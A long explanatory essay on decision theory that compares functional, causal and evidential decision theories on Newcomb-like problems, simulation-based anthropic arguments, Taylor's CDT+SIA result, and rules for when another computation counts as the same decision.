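FDT's formula has no term for observations, so FDT is "updateless", like Dai's theory, whereas EDT and CDT are "updateful". Unlike CDT, FDT also allows logical as well as physical causes in its graph. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
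|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT suggests that an agent can one-box without any unusual view of causation if it evaluates policies instead of acts. This works because an agent's policy is an ordinary physical cause of what a predictor finds when it inspects the agent.

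Updateless CDT defects against a copy of itself because the shared source code physically produces the agent's policy and the copy's policy separately, so changing the agent's policy doesn't change the copy's. FDT instead imagines changing what the source code produces everywhere it runs, so the copy's policy changes along with the agent's. In the graph, this adds an arrow from the agent's policy to the copy's.

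The result for Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's rule, which fits a predictor who examines the agent itself. A predictor who obtains the source code and runs a separate copy is physically in the same position as the other prisoner, so by the same reasoning updateless CDT would two-box. Policy selection therefore doesn't always avoid the dispute over logical causes when agents are programs.

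The graph also shows what information each theory requires. EDT requires only records of what similar agents did and what they got. CDT requires something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the outsider would assign policies instead. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet describe the corresponding experiment for FDT, even in principle, because no one can make a piece of source code produce a different policy everywhere at once. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the same gap and take the graph as given.

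### The argument that the choice influences the prediction

For an agent whose code the predictor runs, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent's act is the output of a function on a certain input.
2. The predictor has computed the same function on the same input.
3. A function has only one output for each input, so the act and the prediction agree unless one of the computations goes wrong.
4. An agent comparing possible acts should preserve, in every case it imagines, any agreement that would hold however it chose.
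5. So when the agent imagines a different act, it should also imagine a different prediction.
6. If the prediction varies with the act across the cases an agent ought to compare, the choice influences the prediction in the sense that matters for deciding.

When the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor runs it, the first three steps describe the set-up and a property of functions. The second step doesn't hold for a predictor who relies on the programmer's home country. It is a separate question when two different computations count as the same function.

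Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it with the example of the calculators. They say that imagining a different act while the decision function stays the same is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

A case devised by Arif Ahmed supports the step in another way. Death tells an agent that they will meet tomorrow. He has already predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and his predictions are perfect. The agent can go to either city for free, dies if Death is there too, and values survival at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a truly random coin, whose toss Death can't predict, and let the coin decide where it goes.

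Let d be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Damascus is worth $1,000(1 − d) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000d. The larger of these is always at least $500. The coin gives an even chance of escaping wherever Death is, so after its $1 price it is worth $499, and the agent turns it down. The agent then dies for certain, as it knew it would, although the coin would have saved it half the time. Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT leaves out a connection that the agent believes exists between its choice and Death's location. They aim the example at two particular versions of CDT and allow that an agent following another version might buy the coin.

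They therefore add a case aimed at every standard version. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus, and surviving in either city is again worth $1,000. Climbing is worth $500 if Death is waiting there, because the agent gets to talk with the gods, and −$1 if he isn't. Wherever Death is, each city is at least as good as the mountain and usually much better.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
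|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Going to Damascus has a higher payoff than climbing wherever Death is. Even if Death is in Damascus, going there is worth $0, while climbing is worth −$1. The same holds for Aleppo, so CDT rules out climbing. But Death is always where the agent goes, so the only payoffs anyone receives are $0 in Damascus, $0 in Aleppo and $500 for climbing, and FDT therefore recommends climbing.

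A causal theorist can reject the fourth step by denying that the agreement would hold whatever the agent chose. On this view, an agent that takes both boxes and finds the second one empty would have got nothing if it had taken only the second box. The predictor would then have been wrong, although it is never actually wrong. One could also dispute the last step by accepting that act and prediction vary together but declining to call this influence.

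### Filled boxes and rich one-boxers

Yudkowsky illustrates the dominance argument for two-boxing with an opaque box that has no back and a friend of the agent who stands behind it. The friend sees either a million dollars or an empty box and cannot signal to the agent. The agent's choice can no longer change what the friend sees.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. Two-boxing is dominant if one holds the contents of the boxes fixed, but one-boxing is better if one holds fixed the match between prediction and act. Every method of imagining alternatives therefore has its own version of dominance, and none is a neutral test. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare the average utility agents get, and by that standard one-boxers do far better.

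Causal theorists such as James Joyce answer that the problem rewards irrationality. A rich eccentric could also pay people to believe that the sky is green, but the payment wouldn't make the belief reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a predictor that makes people rich if they always choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and makes everyone else poor. Nobody would adopt that rule as a theory of rationality.

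They think Newcomb's problem is different because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that this definition still counts a seemingly rigged game as fair. The game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on the player's act, yet an FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to say why the game seems rigged, or to convert it into an equally rigged game against CDT. Until someone finds one, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is too imprecise to test.

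### Schwarz's objections

William MacAskill noted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that few academic decision theorists have discussed FDT in public. Wolfgang Schwarz is one of the few, and his *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) includes much of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper.

Schwarz's first complaint is that FDT gives "insane recommendations". Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody else will ever learn of it. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the person is already being blackmailed.

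A commenter replied in 2022, correctly, that FDT does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes and the demand is small enough. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. Payers always lose $1,000, while refusers lose $1,000,000 only when the blackmailer wrongly expects them to pay. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, so FDT refuses. Above 0.1%, it pays. If the demand is $1 and the damage is the same, FDT pays once the error rate exceeds one in a million. Schwarz answered that some blackmailers would still be reliable enough for FDT to refuse the $1, and one such blackmailer is enough for his objection. Another reply, on LessWrong, was that someone who receives the threat can't assume they are the real target, since they might be a hypothetical version of the target in the blackmailer's forecast.

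Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay lose less, and among people looking at two full transparent boxes, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. FDT does better only if the comparison includes how agents got into these situations. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, but he concedes that he can't prove this test is the right one.

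He gives one example where he thinks FDT agents do worse even over a lifetime. An agent is sure that having a child would make its life miserable, and has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the agent would probably not exist. It would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT it has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent doesn't have the child and lives well.

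Commenters objected that the father's existence did not depend on his own choice in the way that the agent's does, so the two faced different problems. Schwarz replied that the agent only has reason to believe that the choices were the same, and he asked to see FDT applied to the case. Nobody in the thread did this. They would have had to say how far the father's decision depends on the agent's decision function, and FDT has no method yet for drawing that part of the graph.

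Schwarz's alternative to FDT is to change what agents want. A prisoner who follows CDT will cooperate if it cares about its copy's sentence as much as its own. A blackmail target who follows CDT will refuse if it is vengeful enough to prefer mutual ruin, and blackmailers will leave it alone. One commenter complained that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. Changing what agents want also makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent that cares about others still takes both boxes. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks such situations almost never arise.

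A later exchange under the same post cast some doubt on that last point. A commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots feeding a circuit that follows the majority. If two of them agree, the third can't change what the plane does. So if each autopilot considers only the effects of its own output while the other two agree, every command looks equally good, and CDT gives it no reason to send the right one. Schwarz thought a better design would have each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there. But he then considered three human pilots voting on whether to continue or divert, and found that CDT seemed to recommend voting to divert when all three should plainly vote to continue. He called this perplexing "at first glance" and said it looked like a Newcomb problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

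### Three claims about influence

In the theories discussed here, a choice can influence an earlier prediction without anything travelling backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares state explicitly that an FDT agent can know that no signal passes from its act to the predictor. In their graph, arrows run from the decision function to both the act and the prediction, but no arrow joins the act to the prediction.

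A second claim is that the choice settles a mathematical fact, namely what a certain function returns on a certain input. Soares and Levinstein come close to this claim when they write that an agent controls the output of its own algorithm and therefore the output of its twin's, which is the same algorithm. The claim has some merit, because the output results from the agent's deliberation, and anyone else who wants to learn it by running the code has to carry out the same deliberation. But the fact about what the function returns was true before the agent existed, and an agent that considers its other options has to suppose something mathematically false. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions.

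The third claim is only that an agent should deliberate as if its choice settled the matter. TDT was already described this way. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes the instruction to "treat your choice as determining the result of the logical computation". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise compare the cases an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. They add that CDT also has a deterministic agent compare several acts, though the agent can perform only one.

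Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal theorist imagines a two-boxer taking one box, the decision function in that scenario returns "one-box", and nothing about the scenario is impossible. The as-if claim also needs a justification. If the choice doesn't settle the prediction, the reason for pretending that it does must be that agents who pretend do better, and whether they do better again depends on which agents one compares.

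Schwarz wondered why FDT needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, since such agents could exist. But their source code would differ from the agent's own, so the agent would still have to decide whether to imagine the predictor running their code or the agent's actual code.

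## When the agent may itself be the simulation

Causal theorists recommend two-boxing because the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses. But an agent whose predictor runs its source code can't be sure that they are. The predictor's run receives the same input and goes through the same steps as the run in front of the boxes, so the agent can't tell which run it is. If it is the predictor's run, its output causally determines whether the opaque box is full. This is an ordinary causal effect, so CDT may recommend one-boxing without FDT's intervention on a function's output.

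### The calculation

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent once, and both the simulated agent and the real one want the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists the four situations the agent might be in. The table gives the real agent's payoff in each.

| | I am real, simulation one-boxed | I am real, simulation two-boxed | I am simulated, real run will one-box | I am simulated, real run will two-box |
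|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing dominates for the real run and one-boxing dominates for the simulated run, so neither dominates for an agent that doesn't know which run it is. The gain depends only on which run the agent is, and not on what the other run does. If r is the agent's credence that it is the simulated run, the expected gain from one-boxing is

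1,000,000r − 1,000(1 − r).

This is positive when r exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the agent can't tell the two runs apart, r = 1/2 is the natural value, and one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more under CDT. EDT also recommends one-boxing here, so, as Neal points out, this version of the problem can't help anyone choose between the two theories.

As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* explains, the agent here influences either its own act or the prediction, depending on whether it is the real agent or the simulation, whereas under FDT it influences both at once.

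In the 1980s, Neal had the idea that the agent may itself be the simulation, and wrote a paper about it that the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the idea independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal published his own version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He finds it strange that earlier writers missed the point. Lewis had proposed predicting his own choice with an atom-for-atom replica of himself, but didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica.

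Aaronson also argued that predicting a person should require a full simulation. People can base their choice on anything, such as whether the words in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters, so anyone who can reliably predict the choice must be able to predict everything else about the person. Aaronson called this task "you-complete". A commenter objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. The claim matters less for a program, since a predictor with the source code can run all of it.

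### How likely is it that this is the simulation?

An agent's credence about which run it is, or about where or when it is, is called self-locating. The value of this credence is harder to settle when the predictor doesn't always run the agent. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the predictor runs the agent if a fair coin lands tails and fills the box at random if it lands heads, so the predictor is right 75% of the time.

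The agent now runs once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Each time she wakes, they ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew beforehand that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings follow heads.

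In the Newcomb case, a halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and splits it between the two runs, so r = 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three possible runs a credence of 1/3, so r = 1/3. Both values are far above the threshold, so a CDT agent one-boxes either way. More generally, if the predictor runs the agent with probability q, then r is q/2 for a halfer and q/(1 + q) for a thirder. The thirder one-boxes when q exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as in the search over policies. The halfer one-boxes only when q exceeds about 0.002, so between those values a halfer who follows CDT two-boxes even though one-boxing is the best policy.

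Neal defends thirding with a bet that Beauty can take on each waking. It wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. Each toss of heads costs her $3, but each toss of tails earns her $4 over two awakenings, so she does well to accept. If she goes by expected winnings, she accepts only when her credence in heads is below 2/5. Some halfers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, deny that such bets determine what she should believe.

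The general form of thirding is often called the self-indication assumption (SIA). If N(s) is the expected number of times the agent will be in situation s, then under SIA its credence in being in s is N(s) divided by the sum of N over all situations that look the same to it as s, including s itself.

### Taylor's result

In *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), Jessica Taylor proved that the match between thirding and the best policy extends beyond Newcomb's problem to a large class of problems. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world moves from state to state until it ends and pays out a utility. In each state, the agent receives an observation and acts, possibly at random, without remembering anything that came before. "Cartesian" refers to the separation between agent and world. Newcomb's problem fits this form if we treat the predictor's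 simulation as another state in which the agent acts.

Taylor compares two standards for a policy.

- Globally optimal: no other policy has a higher expected utility from the start. This is the updateless standard.
- Locally optimal: whenever the policy might take an act on some observation, that act is best by CDT's lights, if the agent's credences follow SIA and it expects to keep to the policy at every other point.

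Her theorem is that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. To see why, suppose the agent, on observation o, shifts a small amount of probability ε from act b to act a. To a first approximation, its expected utility changes by

ε Σ_s N(s) [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

where the sum runs over the states in which the agent sees o, and Q(s, a) is the expected utility of doing a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The SIA credences are the N(s) divided by their total, so this sum has the same sign as CDT's comparison of a with b. If CDT preferred a to b, the shift would improve the policy, which therefore couldn't have been the best one.

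The 75% predictor gives a numerical check. With r = 1/3, CDT prefers one-boxing by $332,667. Multiplying that by the expected number of runs, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is also the difference between the average payoffs of the one-boxing policy ($750,000) and the two-boxing policy ($251,000).

Counterfactual mugging works the same way if Omega runs the agent on the input "heads" whenever the coin lands tails. An agent that sees heads is then equally likely to be the real run, which loses $100 by paying, and the simulated run, whose payment earns the real agent $10,000. CDT therefore favours paying by $4,950 in expectation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, also concludes that a CDT agent would pay, but presents this as an alternative way to think about CDT, not as how a pure CDT agent would behave.

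A commenter on Taylor's post noted that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already published the result in 1997, in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver.

### The absent-minded driver

A driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two junctions to get home. The junctions look identical, and at each one the driver can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Written as a world program, the problem calls S twice on the same input.

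```
Driver:    if S("junction") is "exit":  return 0
           if S("junction") is "exit":  return 4
           otherwise:                   return 1
```

A deterministic S returns the same answer both times, so it earns 0 or 1, never 4. Suppose instead that S tosses a weighted coin at each call and continues with probability p. Its expected payoff is then 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

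Taylor's theorem implies that a driver who follows this policy has no reason to abandon it at a junction. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so his SIA credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting is therefore worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing at the first junction is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, since he may still exit at the second, and continuing at the second is worth 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so CDT permits him to choose between them with the weighted coin.

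Halfing gives a different result. A halfer who follows the same policy has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first junction, and calculates that continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. He would therefore drive on, even though a policy of always driving on earns 1.

### Why the converse can fail

CDT with SIA also endorses some policies that are not optimal. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for exiting at the first junction, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both, the best policy is always to continue. But a driver who expects to exit every time is certain that he is at the first junction. Exiting there earns him 1, while if he continues, he expects to exit at the second junction and get 0. Under CDT he therefore exits, although always continuing would earn him 2. Each decision is a best response to the other, so he can do better only by changing both.

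CDT can even endorse the worst policy. With these payoffs, continuing with probability p earns 1 − p + 2p² on average. The minimum, 0.875, is at p = 1/4, where CDT rates exiting and continuing as equally good. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a similar case, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one twin faces the choice twice with her memory erased in between. The policies that CDT endorses for the other twin include the best one, cooperating about 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time.

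Newcomb's problem with one simulation has no such trap, because the gain from one-boxing doesn't depend on what the other run does. If the predictor runs the agent three times and goes with the majority, the gain does depend on the other runs. When an agent expects all its runs to two-box, no single simulated run can change the majority, and the real run gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so CDT endorses two-boxing. Neal calculates that the best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which averages eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing.

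A program without a source of randomness can't follow that policy. If it expects every run to one-box, a single simulated run can't change the majority, and the real run would still gain $1,000 by switching. CDT then never endorses one-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000. The three identical autopilots raised the same difficulty. The predictor learns nothing from three runs of a deterministic program that it couldn't learn from one, so it is odd that the extra runs should reverse CDT's advice.

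### Predictors that run nothing

If the predictor simulates nobody, r is zero and the calculation favours two-boxing, as Dai's method did when the predictor guessed from the programmer's home country. Neal also recommends taking both boxes when someone predicts choices with 80% accuracy from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He argues that only simulation could make predictions about human beings almost perfect, so CDT favours one-boxing in exactly the cases where one-boxing seems most attractive.

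A predictor can be accurate about a program without simulating it. If an agent's code is the single line `return "two-box"`, anyone can predict it perfectly by reading it. A predictor can also prove what a longer program will output without running it. An agent that knows its predictor works this way knows that it is not a simulated run, so under CDT it two-boxes, even though the predictor is never wrong.

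Aaronson avoids this conclusion by definition, since he counts anything that can predict your behaviour as another instance of you. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* makes the related argument that if an agent believes something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as a copy and give some credence to being it. The paper shows that whenever the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there are credences under which CDT endorses the best policy.

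But many different sets of credences would work, and the paper looks for ones that justify good policies rather than deriving them from a count of runs. An agent that knows only one run exists has no ordinary evidence that it might be another. The method is also limited when a small change in policy can make the forecast jump. For at least one such problem, the paper proves that CDT doesn't endorse the best policy under any theory that gives positive credence to being each exact copy that might exist and zero credence to situations that can't arise.

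### Telling the runs apart

The agent must also be unable to recognise the simulation. Aaronson imagines someone pinching himself to prove that he is real, and replies that the simulated version does the same. This reply works only if both runs receive the same input. If the input includes the time, and the predictor runs the agent an hour early without adjusting the clock, a CDT agent that knows this will one-box in the simulation, two-box in front of the real boxes, and leave with $1,001,000.

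A CDT agent therefore has a reason to look for clues about which run it is. If it learned that it was the real run, it could take the extra $1,000, and it would lose nothing by learning that it was the simulated run, because it would one-box anyway. Weak clues would not change its choice. Even if the agent is 99% sure that it is real, r is 0.01, ten times the threshold.

For human participants, Neal says the predictor would have to simulate the whole room and isolate the real room from the outside world. The task is much easier when the participant is a program in an artificial environment, because the predictor can copy both and run them on a faster computer.

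### What the simulated run wants

The simulated agent gets none of the money and probably stops running soon after it answers. If it doesn't care what the real agent receives, its choice affects nothing it cares about. The agent should then choose as if it were real, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's. He doubts it is even coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their later selves. Partial concern is also enough to favor one-boxing. If the simulated agent values each of the real agent's dollars at a fraction c of a dollar of its own, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000cr exceeds 1,000(1 − r). With r = 1/2, c need only exceed 0.001.

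With a program, the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the utility function. Dai's agents have preferences about how the whole world program runs, so an agent has the same goal in both runs. A program might instead maximise a reward signal in its own run. If the predictor's simulation includes a pretend payout, the program gets $1,000 more in pretend money by two-boxing, whatever the pretend box holds. It therefore two-boxes in both runs, so the predictor leaves the real box empty.

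### A simulation without experience

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a conscious mind is conscious. Someone who rejects this view might say that a simulation has no experiences. A participant who has experiences would then know that he is real. Neal thinks this participant should treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes.

A program gains nothing by reasoning "I have experiences, so I am the real run, so I will take both boxes". The simulated run carries out the same steps, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Both runs also compute their credence in being real from the same input, so they get the same result. If that credence is 100%, every simulated run is mistaken. A sceptic about machine experience can answer that an unconscious run believes nothing, so nobody is mistaken.

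Neal leaves open whether an AI should decide as a human would, partly because it isn't clear whether two identical runs make two conscious beings or one. If they make one, the question "which run am I?" may have no answer.

### Where ordinary causation is enough

CDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor simulates the agent once, the agent can't tell the simulation from the real run, and the agent gives some weight to what the real run receives. The argument extends to transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging under the same conditions. With several simulations, CDT permits the best policy if the agent can randomise, but it may also permit a much worse one.

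The argument doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, even though each prisoner is unsure which of the two it is. Each cares about its own score, and defecting raises that score in either room, so a CDT agent still defects. If both copies cared only about the score of the prisoner in the first room, they would cooperate under CDT, because cooperating would raise that score by 3 or 4 points if done in the second room and lower it by only 1 or 2 if done in the first.

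The argument also fails when the predictor has too little computing power to run the agent. Taylor says it is unclear how to extend her result to such cases, for example when the agent simulates the predictor.

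## When another computation counts as the same decision

A predictor that can't run the agent's code may run something else, such as a shortened version of it or an independently written program. In Dai's model, the agent tries each possible output at every place where the world program calls S, so it needs a rule for which computations are calls to S. The rule is easy to state for exact copies, but harder when the predictor's program looks different from the agent's, gives the same answer only most of the time, or doesn't use the agent's reasoning at all.

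### A predictor with different code

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gave Newcomb's problem a predictor that shares none of the agent's text. The agent is a program called agent(), which takes no input, and the predictor is a separate program called agent2(). The agent knows that agent2() gives the same output as agent(), but the two may reach it by different methods, like the two programs that doubled a number by adding and by counting. His world program looks like this:

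```
world2:    if agent2() is "one-box":  opaque = 1000000
           otherwise:                 opaque = 0
           if agent() is "one-box":   return opaque
           otherwise:                 return opaque + 1000
```

Suppose the agent searches this program for its own name, or for code identical to its own. It finds one call, in the third line, and tries both outputs there. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever agent2() returns, so the agent two-boxes. But then agent2() also returns "two-box", and the agent gets only $1,000.

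In another version, world3(action), the problem statement includes the agent's action as an explicit parameter. The payoffs are the same, but Nesov thinks the parameter makes it easy for the agent to overlook the prediction. He suggests replacing the parameter with agent() and then discarding the information about where the substitution was made. The result is what he calls a constant program, which takes no input and always gives the same output. The agent then has to work out for itself how that output depends on its decision.

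The agent deduces that if agent() returns "one-box", then agent2() also returns "one-box", the opaque box is full, and the world program returns $1,000,000. It likewise deduces that if agent() returns "two-box", the world program returns $1,000. Once it has derived both statements, it one-boxes, without having to find a copy of itself. In a comment, Nesov added that the line for the real choice could call a third program, agent3(), so that agent() appeared nowhere in the world program. He called this "ambient control", because the agent may affect the result from anywhere in the program.

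The output of a constant program is already fixed, which seems to leave nothing to decide. Nesov replied that the agent usually can't work out that output in advance. The agent usually can't work out its own decision either, but it can make a statement about that decision true by deciding, and anything it has deduced from the statement is then true as well.

### Drescher's question

Gary Drescher raised a related question with Dai. Dai's program for Newcomb's problem contains S twice, whereas a causal theorist would put the fixed code S₀ in the line for the prediction. Drescher thought Dai's version was correct, but asked what principle selects it, since a decision theory is supposed to tell us what depends on the decision.

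Another participant replied that if two world programs give different results for some S, the problem description must be incomplete. Drescher answered that the two programs describe the same physical set-up. He thought the solution was incomplete instead, because the decision theory should work out the consequences of outputs that S doesn't return.

Dai explained that S in his programs was a constant, a particular piece of code, not a variable. If S₀ is that same code, writing out both subroutines in full makes the two world programs identical, so there is no longer a choice between them. Nesov's agent works from such a text. The disagreement is then about the agent's deductions. When Nesov's agent supposes that its code returns "one-box", it supposes the same of any program it knows to have the same output. This gives Drescher a principle, but a causal theorist will extend the supposition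 only to the effects of the agent's own act, and nothing in the text of the world program rules that out.

### Six rules and four predictors

Several rules could settle which computations count as the agent's decision. The table applies six of them to four predictors:

- one runs a copy of the agent in which someone has renamed the variables;
- one runs a copy that someone has deliberately made unreadable, inside an emulator, a program that imitates another computer;
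- one runs a simplified model of the agent that is right 90% of the time;
- one knows only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box.

"Yes" means that the prediction counts as the same decision, so the agent should one-box.

| Rule | Renamed copy | Unreadable copy in an emulator | Simplified model | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | no | no | no | no |
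| Same algorithm | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Same function on all inputs | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same output on this input | yes | yes | when it is right | when it is right |
| Provably the same output | yes | if the agent finds a proof | only if a proof covers this input | no |
| Statistical correlation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Identical text is easy to check, and Howard's self-recognising program relied on it. But renaming a variable defeats the check without changing the program's behaviour. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that FDT will reliably cooperate only with exact copies of its source code until someone explains when two algorithms are similar enough.

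**Same algorithm** means that the two programs use the same method, step by step. The renamed copy meets this standard. The emulator may carry out hundreds of small steps for each of the agent's steps, and the unreadable copy may contain added steps that do nothing, so whether either uses the same method as the agent depends on how finely one divides the method into steps. The rule excludes Nesov's agent2() if it computes its output by a different method.

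Under the rule **same function on all inputs**, two computations count as the same decision if they always give the same output for the same input, even if they use different methods. This rule is closest to the official version of FDT, since Soares and Levinstein write that all instantiations of a function vary together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines. *Notes on “Can you control the past”* adds that if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which run is really you. But the rule is stricter than Newcomb's problem requires. If a predictor's program matched the agent on every input except a certain chess position, it would compute a different function but still predict perfectly whether the agent takes one box.

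The criterion **same output on this input** avoids that difficulty but counts too many computations as the same decision. A program containing only `return "one-box"` has the same output as any agent that one-boxes. The nationality predictor also outputs "one-box" for a Scot who one-boxes, and would have done so even if the Scot had taken both boxes. The criterion compares only the actual outputs, so it doesn't test whether they would still match if the agent chose differently.

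The rule **provably the same output** requires the agent to prove that two outputs are equal before it knows what they are. This is simple for the renamed copy, since renaming variables consistently never changes what a program returns. For the copy in the emulator, the agent also has to prove that the emulator works. The program that always returns "one-box" fails the test, because the agent would have to prove what it will choose before choosing it. But an outsider who has already run the agent can easily prove that the outputs are equal. Whether two computations count as the same decision under this rule therefore depends on who is trying to prove it and what they have already computed.

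**Statistical correlation** doesn't require any code and handles the simplified model easily, but it also counts nationality if that correlates with the decision. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), points out that this rule would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT and bring back the smoking lesion problem. FDT's defenders could count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a case in which the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking does no harm in this case, but the restricted rule recommends giving it up because it correlates with the algorithm's output.

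### A model that is right 90% of the time

The simplified model is a hard case because it could be right 90% of the time for very different reasons. It might reproduce the agent's reasoning, with a random fault one time in ten. It might use a different method and reach the same answer on 90 of 100 problems. Or it might return "one-box" every time, in a population where 90% of agents one-box, so that everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000.

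Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT can't guide decisions involving such models. Applying the theory requires knowing what the model would have returned if the agent's function had a different output, and he sees no fact that could settle this for two functions that are merely similar. In the LessWrong thread *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?*, someone similarly complained that FDT doesn't account for functions that are correlated but not equivalent. One reply suggested treating the correlation as uncertainty about whether the functions are equivalent.

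*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post defending the theory, uses this idea. Let p be the probability that the model's output matches the agent's whichever way the agent chooses, and suppose that otherwise the choice doesn't affect the model's output. The expected gain from one-boxing is then 1,000,000p − 1,000, the same formula as for the predictor that sometimes runs the agent's code and otherwise tosses a coin. If p is 0.9, one-boxing is better by $899,000. Against the model that always returns "one-box", p is zero and one-boxing loses $1,000, even though this model is also right about 90% of agents. The agent therefore can't use the model's accuracy as p and has to find out how the model works.

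### Nationality, genes and sharp switches

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT two-boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor could go by the agent's nationality or past choices, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing the agent will then find it hard to leave behind. None of these methods involves running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill thinks the intuition for one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method, so a theory that two-boxes in these cases loses much of its motivation.

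Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, replied that it isn't clear we should want to one-box against such weak methods. He distinguished Newcomb problems in which the prediction is correlated with the choice from those in which it depends on the agent's function, and suggested that FDT needs to one-box only in the latter. An agent that learns it is English and that the predictor looks only at this can't get the million by one-boxing.

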